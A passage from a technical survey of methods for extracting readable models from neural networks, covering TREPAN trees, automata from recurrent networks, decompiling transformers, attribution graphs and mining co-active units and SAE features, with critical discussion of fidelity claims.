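5. Turn a node into a leaf once it is about 95% certain that the network puts at least 95% of the node's inputs in one class. Stop when the tree has 15 tests.

The loan network shows how step 3 works. The condition "has a job" matches the network's decision for six of the eight possible applicants. Requiring both a job and a home also matches six, but everyone who passes this test gets a loan. Its gain ratio, the measure TREPAN uses to compare tests, is therefore higher (0.38 against 0.19). Adding "no debts" while still requiring only two conditions gives the test 2 of {job, home, no debts}, which matches all eight decisions and has a gain ratio of 1.

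In step 4, a node that 40% of inputs reach, where the tree has a fidelity of 95%, scores 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. A node that 10% of inputs reach, with a fidelity of 60%, scores 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so it goes first.

The original version generates an input by drawing each attribute's value separately from that attribute's distribution in the training data. This can produce unrealistic combinations, such as a retired teenager. Craven and Shavlik's *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* describes a later version that re-estimates the distributions at every node from the training examples that reach it.

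The original experiments used four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters, recognising the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and classifying members of the US Congress by their votes. The networks had a single hidden layer with up to 40 units.

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in tree, TREPAN | Tests in tree, C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
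| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, and significantly so on all but promoters. They also had fewer tests, though an M-of-N test takes longer to read than a single condition. TREPAN's promoter tree had about twice as many conditions as C4.5's (23.8 against 11.2), while its protein-coding tree had less than a quarter as many (36 against 155).

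A tree can agree with an accurate network on most examples just by being accurate itself, so high fidelity alone doesn't establish Craven and Shavlik's claim that the trees closely approximate their networks. A classifier that made no errors would agree with the promoter network on 90.6% of examples, which is more than TREPAN's tree did. The share of the network's errors that the tree repeats is a better sign of imitation. This share can be calculated from the percentages in the table because each task has two classes, so two models agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. The heart-disease tree repeated about 90% of its network's errors, and the promoter tree repeated about 40%.

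In the later experiments, which covered five tasks, the extracted trees were 1 to 3.2 percentage points less accurate than the networks and 2.4 to 8.6 points more accurate than C4.5's trees. Craven and Shavlik had chosen tasks on which networks do better than C4.5, since there is little reason to extract a tree otherwise. The tree for the promoter task was now much longer, with over 100 conditions compared with seven in C4.5's tree.

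### Automata from recurrent networks

A decision tree suits inputs with a fixed number of attributes. Recurrent networks process sequences of any length, so a readable model that imitates one needs some form of memory. A finite automaton's memory is its current state, which it updates after reading each symbol. It accepts a string if the last symbol leaves it in an accepting state and rejects the string otherwise.

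In 1992, Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to classify strings of 0s and 1s. The activations of N units, each between 0 and 1, form the network's state. After each symbol, the new activation of unit i is

Sᵢ(new) = g(Σ Wᵢⱼₖ · Sⱼ · Iₖ)

where the sum runs over all state units j and input units k, and g is an S-shaped function. Only one input unit is active at a time, so each symbol selects its own table of weights for getting from the old state to the new one. This resembles the transition table of an automaton.

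Giles and colleagues noticed that the states of a trained network tend to form clusters, and treated each cluster as a state of an automaton. To find the clusters, they divide the range of each of the network's N units into q equal intervals, which splits the space of activations into q^N boxes. Starting from the network's initial state, the algorithm feeds in each possible symbol and records the box in which the new state lands. It repeats this from each new box until no more appear. If several states fall into the same box, it follows only the first.

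*Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) illustrates the method on the language of strings without three 0s in a row. The example has two state units and q = 3, which gives nine boxes. The transitions below are invented, but the set-up is the same.

| Box | First string to reach it | Accepting? | Next box after 0 | Next box after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
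| 1 | (empty) | yes | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | yes | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 00 | yes | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 01 | yes | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 000 | no | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 0001 | no | 5 | 6 |

The search reaches only six of the nine boxes. Boxes 1 and 4 are both accepting and lead to the same boxes, so a standard procedure merges them, and it merges 5 and 6 for the same reason. Of the four remaining states, three correspond to strings that end in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, and the fourth to strings that already contain three 0s in a row.

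Giles and colleagues also tried a randomly generated language that requires a ten-state automaton, without looking at its rules. From networks of two sizes, they extracted a ten-state automaton that matched the language exactly. The networks themselves all misclassified some of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, usually less than 1%.

Omlin and Giles compared networks and automata more systematically. They trained 25 networks on each of five training sets and extracted automata with every q from 2 to 10. They kept only "consistent" automata, which classify every training string correctly. The table gives average error rates on random strings of 100 symbols.

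| Training strings | Network | Smallest consistent automaton | Other consistent automata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.61% | 0.02% | 2.00% |
| 700 | 7.07% | 1.35% | 3.24% |
| 300 | 26.23% | 12.00% | 19.84% |
| 100 | 48.50% | 38.52% | 38.63% |
| 50 | 61.17% | 42.91% | 42.23% |

The automata classify strings more accurately than the networks because small inaccuracies in a network's state can build up over a long string, while an automaton is in an exact state at every step. Avoiding the network's errors also makes an automaton a less faithful copy. If a network misclassifies 4.6% of strings, an automaton with almost no errors can agree with it on only about 95% of strings.

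Similar accuracy does not show that an extracted model makes the same predictions as the network either. Craven and Shavlik report that Lawrence and colleagues extracted automata from networks that predicted whether exchange rates would rise or fall. The networks were right 53.4% of the time and the automata 53.1%. Two predictors with these accuracies could agree on almost every day, or on as few as 6.5% of days.

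### Learning an automaton by queries

The box method becomes impractical for larger networks, since 50 units with two intervals each give more than 10¹⁵ boxes. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) instead used L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a given string is in the language. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, returns a string on which it fails. Finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed set of examples is NP-hard, but L* needs only polynomial time because it can choose its queries.

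L* distinguishes states by adding the same endings to different strings. For the language without three 0s in a row, three endings are enough:

| String so far | Add nothing | Add 0 | Add 00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | accept | accept |
| 0 | accept | accept | reject |
| 00 | accept | reject | reject |
| 000 | reject | reject | reject |

Every row is different, so the automaton needs four states. The string 001 gives the same row as the empty string, so both lead to the same state.

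Running a string through the network answers a membership query. Equivalence queries are harder because there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues answer them approximately, by comparing the proposed automaton with a second one built by dividing the network's states into regions, as in the older method. The division starts with a single region. When two strings fall into the same region but lead to different states of the proposed automaton, there must be an ending after which that automaton accepts one string and rejects the other. The method adds this ending to both strings and runs them through the network. Suppose 0 and 00 share a region and the ending is another 0. The network accepts 00 and rejects 000, so the proposal was right to separate them and the region needs splitting. If the network had accepted both or rejected both, either 00 or 000 would have been a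 counterexample, and L* would have revised its proposal.

The method adds a state or splits a region only when an actual input requires it. It stops when the two automata agree, but their agreement does not prove that either is equivalent to the network.

In tests on random languages with ten-state automata, the extracted automata matched their networks on at least 99.8% of strings, even when the strings were 1,000 symbols long. The networks had 50 to 500 units per layer, and extraction took at most 30 seconds. The box method did not finish within 1,000 seconds on the same networks, and its incomplete automata often had more than 60,000 states.

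The queries also exposed errors. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem". Random sampling found no errors in 400 seconds. An automaton for the correct email format would have had 100% fidelity to the network on the test set, even though the network had learned something else. Weiss and colleagues could not extract a usable automaton from this network. Their last attempt had 134 states and was barely better than chance on the training strings.

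*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) extends the approach to transformers. A Moore machine is an automaton that gives an output in every state, not only an accept-or-reject result at the end.

### Kolen's objection

These methods can return only finite automata, so they will describe any network as a finite automaton. In the early 1990s, Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that such a description can be an illusion when a network's state varies continuously. In automata theory, two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs, but nearby activations can lead to different outputs.

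Kolen's example is a network with three units that feed back into each other. Its output is A or B, depending on whether the first unit's activation is negative. Kolen started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. At the seventh step, the points began to fall on both sides of the boundary between A and B, and after 50 steps they had spread over the full range of states that the network settles into. A box around the starting points therefore does not meet the definition of a state, and a smaller box would only delay the split. The extraction algorithm of Giles and colleagues would not detect the split because it follows only one point from each box.

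A second argument uses a point moving around a circle at constant speed. An observer checks it at regular intervals and writes "r" when it is on the right and "l" when it is on the left. A fast point might produce rrll and a slower one rrrrllll, and the numbers of r's and l's never differ by more than one. No finite automaton can recognise the sequences for all possible speeds, because that would require counting without limit. Describing them requires a context-free grammar, the next more powerful kind. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the sequences require a context-sensitive grammar, which is more powerful still. The motion is the same in both cases, so Kolen concludes that the complexity comes from the observer.

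This argument depends on combining many speeds. A single point produces at most three different sequences per turn, so this argument applies less directly to one trained network than the first argument does.

Omlin and Giles's results partly support Kolen's argument. With q = 3, 6 and 8, they extracted three different automata from one network, and all three classified the training strings correctly. They chose the smallest, which may not be the right description of the network but is a reasonable choice when the aim is to recover the language behind the training data. Kolen accepts extraction for this purpose, since the network is then only a means of designing an automaton.

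Other researchers responded by changing the network. Zeng and colleagues replaced the continuous state with a discrete one. Das and Mozer developed DOLCE, a network that learns to group its own states into clusters during training. They assumed that each state is a noisy version of one of a finite set of states. Kolen was unimpressed by the discrete networks, because efficient algorithms for learning automata already existed and the clusters resulted from the step function imposed on the network.

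Weiss and colleagues' method goes further towards answering the objection. L* separates states by what happens after further input, the definition Kolen insisted on, and it needs no fixed grid. Yet it still returns a finite automaton even if none is adequate. In one experiment, the networks had learned to recognise balanced parentheses, a task no finite automaton can do when nesting is unlimited. Each automaton that L* proposed was correct up to a certain depth, and each counterexample typically added one level. For one network, the extraction reached a depth of eight, and the automaton agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training strings. Despite this high agreement, the automaton's steady growth is a sign that the network may not be a finite-state machine.

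Wiles, Blair and Bodén show in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that recurrent networks can learn to predict context-free and context-sensitive languages and can generalise in ways that no finite automaton does.

### From fidelity to faithfulness

Like the M-of-N rule for the loan network, an automaton could match a network on every input without describing how the network works. Suppose one network recognises strings without three 0s in a row by counting the 0s at the end of the string, while another stores the last two symbols and sets a permanent flag when a third 0 follows two others. Both accept the same strings, so L* returns the same four-state automaton for both.

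An intervention can distinguish these two networks, although no test of outputs can. After the string 110, the second network has stored 1 and 0. If a researcher overwrites the 1 with a 0, the network will reject the string if the next symbol is 0. The first network has no separate record of that symbol to overwrite. Fidelity tests compare outputs on ordinary inputs, whereas a test of faithfulness has to change something inside the network and compare the result with what the explanation predicts.

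Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, tested clustered states in this way. X trained small two-layer transformers on sequences from a random process that moves between four hidden states with fixed probabilities and produces one of six symbols at each step. X then grouped the transformers' activations into four clusters, matched these to the true states, and estimated the probability of moving from one to another. When the symbols gave clear evidence of the hidden state, the estimates were fairly close to the true probabilities, but clusters from an untrained transformer gave estimates that were almost as close.

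X then replaced an activation with the average activation of the cluster for a chosen state. If the model uses these states, its prediction should move towards the correct prediction for that state. X measured the distance between the two predictions by their KL divergence, which is zero when they are identical. With clear symbols, the distance fell from 0.785 to 0.323, but it rose to 0.938 when X used the average of a wrong cluster. With more ambiguous symbols, it fell from 0.385 to 0.188. With the most ambiguous symbols, the choice of cluster no longer mattered much.

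The results support a state machine as an approximation of the computation under favourable conditions, but not as a full account of it. The best possible predictor for such a process tracks the probability of each hidden state. These probabilities vary continuously and four clusters can only summarise them, so Kolen's objection applies to transformers too.

### Programs from transformers

One can also start with an exact description of a model and simplify it, instead of imitating the model and then testing the copy. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) do this with small transformers in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. RASP is a programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021, with operations that correspond to the parts of a transformer. "Select" determines how much each position matters to each other position, "aggregate"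 combines information from the selected positions, and element-wise operations transform the result at each position. For example, a program can find the more common symbol in a string by weighting all positions equally, averaging their symbols and outputting the one with the larger share. In the string 0010, the share of 0s is 3/4 and the share of 1s is 1/4, so the program outputs 0.

Huang and colleagues prove that they can translate a GPT-2-style transformer into a program with exactly the same outputs if linear functions can replace its normalisation steps, which rescale the activations. The program's variables represent the paths that information can take through the layers, so the program grows exponentially with the size of the model. In a second stage, they therefore remove parts that have little effect on the output and replace learned operations with simple ones from a library,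 such as checking whether two symbols are the same. The simplified program must match the model's predictions at every relevant position on at least 90% of inputs.

The method often produced short programs for models that could handle inputs longer than those in training. One program finds the majority by comparing shares as above, and others copy text or count brackets. For models that failed on longer inputs, the method found no simple program. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models rely on more entangled mechanisms.

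The first translation is faithful by construction, but the simplified program may not be. It can differ from the model on up to one input in ten, and Drori's results on sparse circuits show that pruning can create a mechanism the full model does not use. The method also covers only small models with an older way of representing positions. *Weights to Code* (2026) takes an approach closer to Das and Mozer's, extracting programs from a special architecture, the Discrete Transformer.

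### Replacement models

Researchers cannot extract complete programs from large language models, so they describe the computation behind one output at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) does this with a replacement model, an approach that Barez and colleagues compare to the early extraction of automata. The replacement model uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to produce a feedforward layer's output from its input, so they can replace the layer. In the paper's version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that feedforward layer and every later one. The replacement model keeps the original attention heads.

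The replacement model does not always predict the same next word as the original. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add an error term, the difference between the original layer's output and the transcoders' output. They also fix the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected model then gives exactly the original output for that prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another is the product of the first feature's strength and fixed weights. An attribution graph shows the most important of these effects, from the words of the prompt through the features to the predicted word.

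TREPAN's fidelity had to be measured, but here the error terms guarantee a perfect match on the prompt, even with a useless transcoder. The match is therefore no evidence for the graph. Large error terms mean that much of the computation remains unexplained. Even when they are small, the features may not interact in the original model as they do in the graph, because a transcoder feature can pass directly to a late layer something that the original computes in several steps. To test a graph, researchers suppress or strengthen a feature in the original model and check whether the later features and the predicted word change as the graph implies.

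## Mining activations for sets of units that are active together

An attribution graph explains one output for one prompt. Researchers can find structure that recurs across many inputs by recording which units are active on each input and searching the resulting table for itemsets, which here are sets of units that are active together.

### Level-by-level search

Apriori, one of the algorithms that Agrawal and Srikant published in 1994, relies on the fact that no itemset can be more frequent than any of its subsets. It counts small sets first and builds larger ones only from sets that reached the minimum support. With a minimum support of 2, it would search the loan table as follows:

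1. Count each unit. A is active on four applicants and B, C and D on three each, so all four qualify.
2. Count the six pairs. {A, B} has a support of 3, and {A, D} and {B, D} have a support of 2. The other three pairs fall short.
3. Form a triple only if all its pairs qualified. The only such triple is {A, B, D}, with a support of 2.
4. Stop, because the set of all four units contains pairs that failed.

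This search counts 11 of the 15 possible sets. The saving is much larger in a table with thousands of columns and few active units per row, where most pairs fail.

Eight sets qualify, but some are redundant. An itemset is **closed** if adding any other unit would lower its support. {A, D} is not closed because B is active whenever A and D both are, so adding B leaves the support at 2. Five of the eight sets are closed: {A}, {C}, {D}, {A, B} and {A, B, D}. Listing only these loses no information, since the support of any other frequent set equals the highest support among the closed sets that contain it.

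A frequent itemset is **maximal** if no larger frequent set contains it. Only {C} and {A, B, D} are maximal. We can work out from these two which sets are frequent, but not how frequent they are. For example, we cannot work out that D has a support of 3.

### The pattern explosion

Each layer of LLaMA-3 8B, a mid-sized language model, outputs 4,096 activations per token. Treated as units, these form about 8.4 million pairs, 11.4 billion triples and 11.7 trillion sets of four.

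Apriori can skip most of these sets only if most pairs are rare. If each unit is active on half of all inputs, independently of the others, any three units are active together on about one input in eight. With a minimum support of 10%, all 11.4 billion triples would then qualify, although none would reflect a connection between units. A single large group can also produce too many itemsets, because every subset of a frequent set is frequent too. If 30 units are often all active together, they have more than a billion frequent subsets.

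Keeping only the closed itemsets removes exact duplicates but not near-duplicates. If B were inactive on one of a thousand inputs on which A and D are active, {A, D} and {A, B, D} would both be closed. Noisy data can therefore still produce many nearly identical itemsets.

In *Deep Logic Networks* (2018), Tran and d'Avila Garcez extracted rules from deep belief networks, in which each layer learns to model the activity of the layer below. Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues describe this work as association rule mining in *On GNN explanability with activation rules* (2024). They object that the number of patterns explodes, which makes the results "mostly unusable in practice", though they do not say how many rules the method returned. They designed their own method, INSIDE-GNN, to return only a few rules.

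### INSIDE-GNN

INSIDE-GNN is a method for explaining graph neural networks (GNNs). The input to a GNN is a graph, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Each layer computes a list of activations for every node from that node and its neighbours, so after three layers a node's activations depend on everything within three edges of it. The network uses the nodes' activations to classify the whole graph, for instance by whether a molecule causes mutations.

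The activation table for a layer has a row for every node of every graph and a column for each of the layer's 20 units. An entry is 1 if the activation is above zero and 0 otherwise. A rule links a set of units to one of two decisions. A graph supports the rule if the network makes that decision for it and all the units in the set are active together on at least one of its nodes.

INSIDE-GNN scores a rule by how surprising it is under a background model, which holds a probability for every entry of the table. Frequency affects the score only indirectly. At first, the model reflects only how often each unit is active and how many units are active on each node. Many models would fit these totals, and INSIDE-GNN uses the one with the highest entropy, which adds no further assumptions.

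INSIDE-GNN calculates the information content of a rule by summing −log₂ p over the rule's units and over the graphs that support it, where p is the background probability that the unit is active on the matching node. If several nodes in a graph match, it uses the most surprising one. It then divides the information content by a description length of 1 + 0.6 × the number of units, which represents the effort of reading the rule.

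For example, suppose two units have background probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 on the relevant nodes of ten graphs. Finding both active contributes 1 + 3 = 4 bits per graph, so the score over ten graphs is 40/2.2 = 18.2. A third unit with a probability of 1/4 would add 2 bits per graph. The score rises to 60/2.8 = 21.4 if this unit is active in all ten graphs, but falls to 42/2.8 = 15 if it is active in only seven, in which case the shorter rule is better. To favour rules that are specific to one decision, the method subtracts the same units' score on graphs with the other decision, and it gives more weight to the rarer decision.

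Because adding a unit can raise the score, Apriori's shortcut no longer works. Twenty units allow more than a million sets, and INSIDE-GNN searches them by branch and bound, choosing whether to include each unit in turn. Before following a branch, it calculates an upper bound on the score of any set in the branch, using the information content of the branch's largest set and the description length of its smallest. If this bound is below the best score so far, the search skips the branch. It also skips sets that are not closed.

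Once it has found the best rule, INSIDE-GNN sets the background probability of the rule's units to 1 on the nodes where they are all active. Since −log₂ 1 is 0, these entries no longer add to the score of any rule. In the example, once the three-unit rule has been accepted, its first two units alone would score nothing on the same nodes, and a rule combining the third unit with a new one would score there only for the new one. This removes the near-duplicates that remain among closed itemsets. The search then repeats, stopping after ten rules per layer and decision, or earlier if no remaining rule scores above 10.

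Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues tested the method on three-layer GNNs using six datasets. One, BA2, consists of artificial graphs that contain either a ring of five nodes or a "house" (a square with a triangle on top). The other five contain real molecules.

| Dataset | Graphs | GNN's test accuracy | Rules found | Running time | Agreement with the GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2 | 1,000 | 97% | 20 | 3 minutes | 98% |
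| Aids | 2,000 | 99% | 60 | 1.4 hours | 96% |
| BBBP | 1,640 | 79% | 60 | 1.7 hours | 89% |
| Mutagen | 4,337 | 79% | 60 | 12 hours | 87% |
| DD | 1,168 | 69% | 47 | 59 hours | 86% |
| Proteins | 1,113 | 77% | 29 | 2.3 hours | 87% |

The last column gives the share of test graphs on which a decision tree and the network made the same decision, which rule extraction research calls fidelity. The tree's only input was the number of nodes on which each rule's units were active. The rules therefore preserve most of the information behind the network's decisions, although the 89% for BBBP is less impressive because 76% of its molecules belong to one class.

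Nobody can read such a tree directly, because its tests refer to sets of hidden units. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues therefore looked for properties shared by the nodes on which a rule's units are active. One BA2 rule, which involves six units, applies to 474 graphs that the network classified as containing a house and to 16 others, a confidence of 97%. The nodes on which these units are active are not in a triangle, but one of their two neighbours is. This description fits the bottom corners of the house. In the Mutagen data, some rules matched fragments that chemists already knew to be toxic, such as aromatic nitro groups. Several rules matched the same fragment, possibly because INSIDE-GNN mines each layer separately and so cannot remove redundancy between layers.

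### The reported gains in fidelity

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues also used the rules to explain single decisions, by highlighting the part of a graph around the nodes where a rule applies. They compared INSIDE-GNN with three well-known methods (GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and PGM-Explainer) and a gradient-based method. In this comparison, "fidelity" instead means the share of graphs for which the network changes its decision when the highlighted part is removed.

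The abstract reports improvements of up to 200%, while the text gives average gains of 207% for this measure and 231% for a similar one based on predicted probabilities. These figures are hard to reconcile with the published scores. Depending on the dataset, INSIDE-GNN's best version changed the decision 1.7 to 3.2 times as often as the best competitor. The average was 2.3 times as often, an increase of about 130%.

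| Dataset | INSIDE-GNN, best version | Best competitor | INSIDE-GNN, five edges | Best competitor, five edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2 | 91.7% | 51.7% | 91.7% | 51.6% |
| Aids | 9.7% | 3.0% | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| BBBP | 33.6% | 19.8% | 26.0% | 12.5% |
| Mutagen | 83.3% | 40.0% | 62.9% | 30.5% |
| DD | 66.3% | 33.9% | 42.1% | 8.5% |
| Proteins | 65.1% | 20.7% | 8.6% | 8.1% |

Part of INSIDE-GNN's advantage comes from the set-up. For each graph, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues chose the rule with the highest fidelity, the same measure they used to compare the methods. The explanations also differed in size. For Proteins, INSIDE-GNN's best version highlighted 59% of a graph on average, compared with less than 5% for PGM-Explainer. When every method could highlight only five edges, the advantage almost disappeared on Proteins but remained clear on the other datasets.

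A second test keeps only the highlighted part of each graph. A good explanation should leave the decision unchanged. On the Aids data, the decision changed for 81% of graphs with INSIDE-GNN and 1% with GNNExplainer, but GNNExplainer kept about half of each graph, while INSIDE-GNN kept at most 18%. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues suggest that one rule is not enough for complex data and that an explanation should combine several.

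Both tests change the input graph without changing the units. They can show that the rules identify relevant parts of a molecule, but only ablating the units in a rule could show whether the GNN uses them.

### Activation patterns in formal verification

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022), Geng, Le and colleagues mined activation patterns to prove that a network cannot misclassify certain inputs. Such proofs usually cover only images that differ very slightly from a given image. Two real images of the same handwritten digit differ far more, so these proofs do not extend to new images. Geng and colleagues instead tried to cover all images that share an activation pattern.

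For each digit, they counted how often each unit was active on the training images. A unit enters the pattern as "on" if it is active on at least 99% of the digit's images and as "off" if it is inactive on at least 99%. All other units can be either on or off. Because the procedure counts each unit separately, it needs only one pass through the data and avoids the pattern explosion.

Applying a 99% threshold to each unit does not guarantee that 99% of images follow the whole pattern. By the Apriori principle, a pattern is at most as frequent as its rarest element, and it can be much rarer because different images can deviate from it at different units. Between 71% and 84% of the test images followed the pattern for their digit. With a 90% threshold, more units entered the pattern, and only 11% of the test images of the digit 1 followed it.

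For the digit 1, a verification program called Marabou proved that the network correctly classifies every possible image that follows the 99% pattern. The rule therefore has 100% confidence over all inputs, whereas mining can only measure confidence on the available data. The abstract's figure of 84% refers to this digit alone (959 of 1,135 test images). A looser pattern, containing only units that behaved the same way on all training images of the digit, covered 99% of the test images. But Marabou could then rule out confusion with only two of the nine other digits, even among images close to one particular example.

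The pattern also makes the proof easier by fixing the state of some ReLU units. Each unit left free can be on or off, which can double the number of cases, so checking a rule can take exponential time. The patterns helped less for a network that classifies colour photographs. At ten times the usual distance from the original image, Marabou could verify three of seven images, each against only one wrong class.

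Geng and colleagues use the word "mining" for their counting procedure but do not discuss itemset mining.

### Co-occurring features in sparse autoencoders

Some mechanistic interpretability researchers have looked for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that are active together. Few features are active on each token, so there are far fewer combinations to count than with ordinary units. If half of 4,096 units are active on a token, that token adds to the counts of 2.1 million pairs and 1.4 billion triples. If 32 SAE features are active, it adds to only 496 pairs and 4,960 triples, however many features the SAE has.

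Ideally, SAE features would be independent, so that researchers could interpret each one by itself. In *Features that Fire Together Wire Together*, Clarke (2024) reported that features are active together more often than chance would predict, even in large SAEs. Groups of these features cover a range of related meanings, such as the days of the week or positions in a web address. Clarke could make sense of only some of these groups by looking at each feature separately, which suggested that researchers may have to interpret each of the other groups as a whole.

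A later summary of the work, Clarke's *SAE Latent Co-occurrence*, concludes, however, that features in GPT-2 small, an early language model, can still largely be interpreted one at a time, even when they belong to groups that are active together. The groups also become smaller and rarer as the SAE grows, probably because a larger dictionary splits broad features into narrower ones. If so, features co-occur partly because the dictionary is too coarse, and there is less reason to mine sets of features in large SAEs than in small ones.

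*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) links features from different layers of the same model when their activity is highly correlated. The links showed that some features become more specialised in later layers. They also helped identify mistakes in automatic labels, since a wrong label often did not fit the labels of neighbouring features. In ablation tests, the correlations often but not always corresponded to causal connections.

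A network of such links records only pairs of features, whereas itemset mining would also count larger sets. Suppose features 1 and 2 are active together on some tokens, 2 and 3 on others, and 1 and 3 on others again. The links would connect all three features even if no token activates them all. Apriori would count the tokens that activate all three and find a support of zero.

### Neural chunks

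In *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) start from the psychological idea that people make sense of a stream of perceptions by grouping recurring parts into chunks. They use three methods to look for similar chunks in the activations of neural networks.

The first method is for small recurrent networks. It groups each unit's activations into several levels and writes the network's state as a string of digits, one for each unit. A network with 12 units and five levels might be in state 213211131132 after reading the letter B. The method then merges states that often follow one another into longer chunks, and repeats this with the chunks. In one experiment, a table of states was enough to identify the current input letter without error on test data. When Wu and colleagues replaced the network's state with a state for a different letter, its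 prediction changed accordingly.

Wu and colleagues collected the activations of large language models at every occurrence of a word such as "cheese" and kept the units that stayed close to their average each time. These units and their average values form the word's chunk. Chunks resemble the patterns of Geng and colleagues, except that each unit has a typical value instead of being on or off. In LLaMA-3, the chunks indicated the presence of a word more reliably than individual SAE features did. That comparison favours the chunks, since each could use many units selected for that word. Setting the units to their average values made the model write about cheese, and setting them to zero could make it avoid the word.

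The third method needs no labels. It learns a dictionary of 2,000 activation patterns per layer and represents each activation by the single most similar pattern, whereas an SAE combines several features. The average similarity was only about 0.5, where 1 means the same direction, so a single pattern leaves out much of the activation.

Of the MI studies of recurring activity, this one comes closest to citing the older field. Wu and colleagues mention Agrawal and Srikant's 1995 paper on mining sequential patterns and a later paper by Mohammed Zaki, but only in a remark on text compression. They cite no work on itemset mining.

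### Attention patterns at scale

The attention pattern of a head is a table of how much each position in a text draws on each earlier one. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) collected between 79 million and 211 million of these tables from each of three models that write code. The models had to fill in missing parts of Java programs, such as a variable name, a number or a closing bracket.

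Katzy and colleagues treated each table as a small image. They trained a network to reconstruct images with half of the area hidden, then clustered the images using the network's internal description of each one, a list of 512 numbers. Comparing all images at once would have taken too much computation, so they clustered each head's images separately. Some clusters showed known patterns, such as the diagonal lines typical of heads that continue a repeated sequence. Others showed squares that Katzy and colleagues had not found in earlier work, and that did not appear when the input was random.

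They then described each prediction by one cluster number per head and trained a classifier to judge from these numbers whether the prediction was correct. The classifier was right in 55% to 70% of cases, depending on the task, compared with 50% for guessing. Switching off some of the heads that mattered most to the classifier improved the model. In the best case, it gave 271 more correct answers among 2,000 predictions, which is the 13.6% in the abstract. Half of the 2,000 had been wrong before the change. The gain in normal use could be much smaller, because a model that is usually right has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to lose. Switching off too many heads, often a few hundred, turned all the correct answers into wrong ones.

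Katzy and colleagues use "Pattern Mining" as the title of a section on clustering, and they cite no work on itemset mining. Their classifier's input is still a suitable starting point for itemset mining, because it is a table with one row per prediction and 720 to 1,920 columns. They report the importance of each head separately, whereas itemsets could show which combinations of attention patterns tend to precede an error.

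### What yes/no coding loses

INSIDE-GNN and the patterns of Geng and colleagues reduce each activation to yes or no. In a ReLU network, this preserves something exact. An active unit passes on its weighted sum unchanged and an inactive one outputs zero, so if one knows the state of every unit, the output is a fixed linear function of the input. In the loan network, whenever A and C are active and B is not, the output is

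2 × job + 2 × home − 3 × debts − 0.75

The states determine this formula but not its result, which is −1.75 for an applicant with a job and debts and 0.25 for one who also owns a home. This is why the decompositional rule for this network was wrong in one of eight cases.

Yes/no coding loses more information when features share units. Suppose one feature sets two units to 2 and 1, while another sets them to 1 and 2. Both features make both units active, so they produce identical rows in the table. In general, the coding merges all directions in activation space that make the same units positive. If superposition is common, an itemset of ordinary units can stand for several unrelated features.

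Zero is also a natural threshold only for units whose activations cannot be negative. The activations that one transformer layer passes to the next can have either sign, and a large negative value may matter as much as a large positive one. Even with ReLU units, an activation just above zero counts the same as a very strong one.

Using more levels would recover some of this information. NeuroRule gave each hidden unit as many levels as accuracy required, and Geng and colleagues propose three levels (zero or below, up to 1, and above 1) for future work. But every level becomes a separate item, which makes the pattern explosion worse. With five levels per unit, a layer of 4,096 units has 210 million possible pairs of items and 1.4 trillion triples. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues list only active units in their rules. They expect that including inactive units would describe the network better,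 but this would double the number of items.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) partly address this problem because they learn directions before anyone applies a threshold. Two features that share units then have separate columns in the table, and most entries are exactly zero. Reducing the entries to yes/no values still discards how strongly each feature is active, and any errors the SAE made in separating the features remain in the table.

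## Choosing a few patterns by compression

INSIDE-GNN avoids near-duplicate rules by finding one rule at a time and discounting what earlier rules have explained. Pattern set mining instead scores a whole set of patterns at once. Many methods base this score on the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which prefers the set that gives the shortest total description of the data.

### Two-part descriptions

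Galbrun (2022), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining*, illustrates the idea with strings of letters. A short program can print "baobab" a thousand times. If the same three letters come in random order, the program has to contain the whole string. Regular data therefore have shorter descriptions, and a description's length shows how much of the regularity it captures.

Pattern miners usually split the description into two parts and minimise their sum:

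L(M) + L(D | M)

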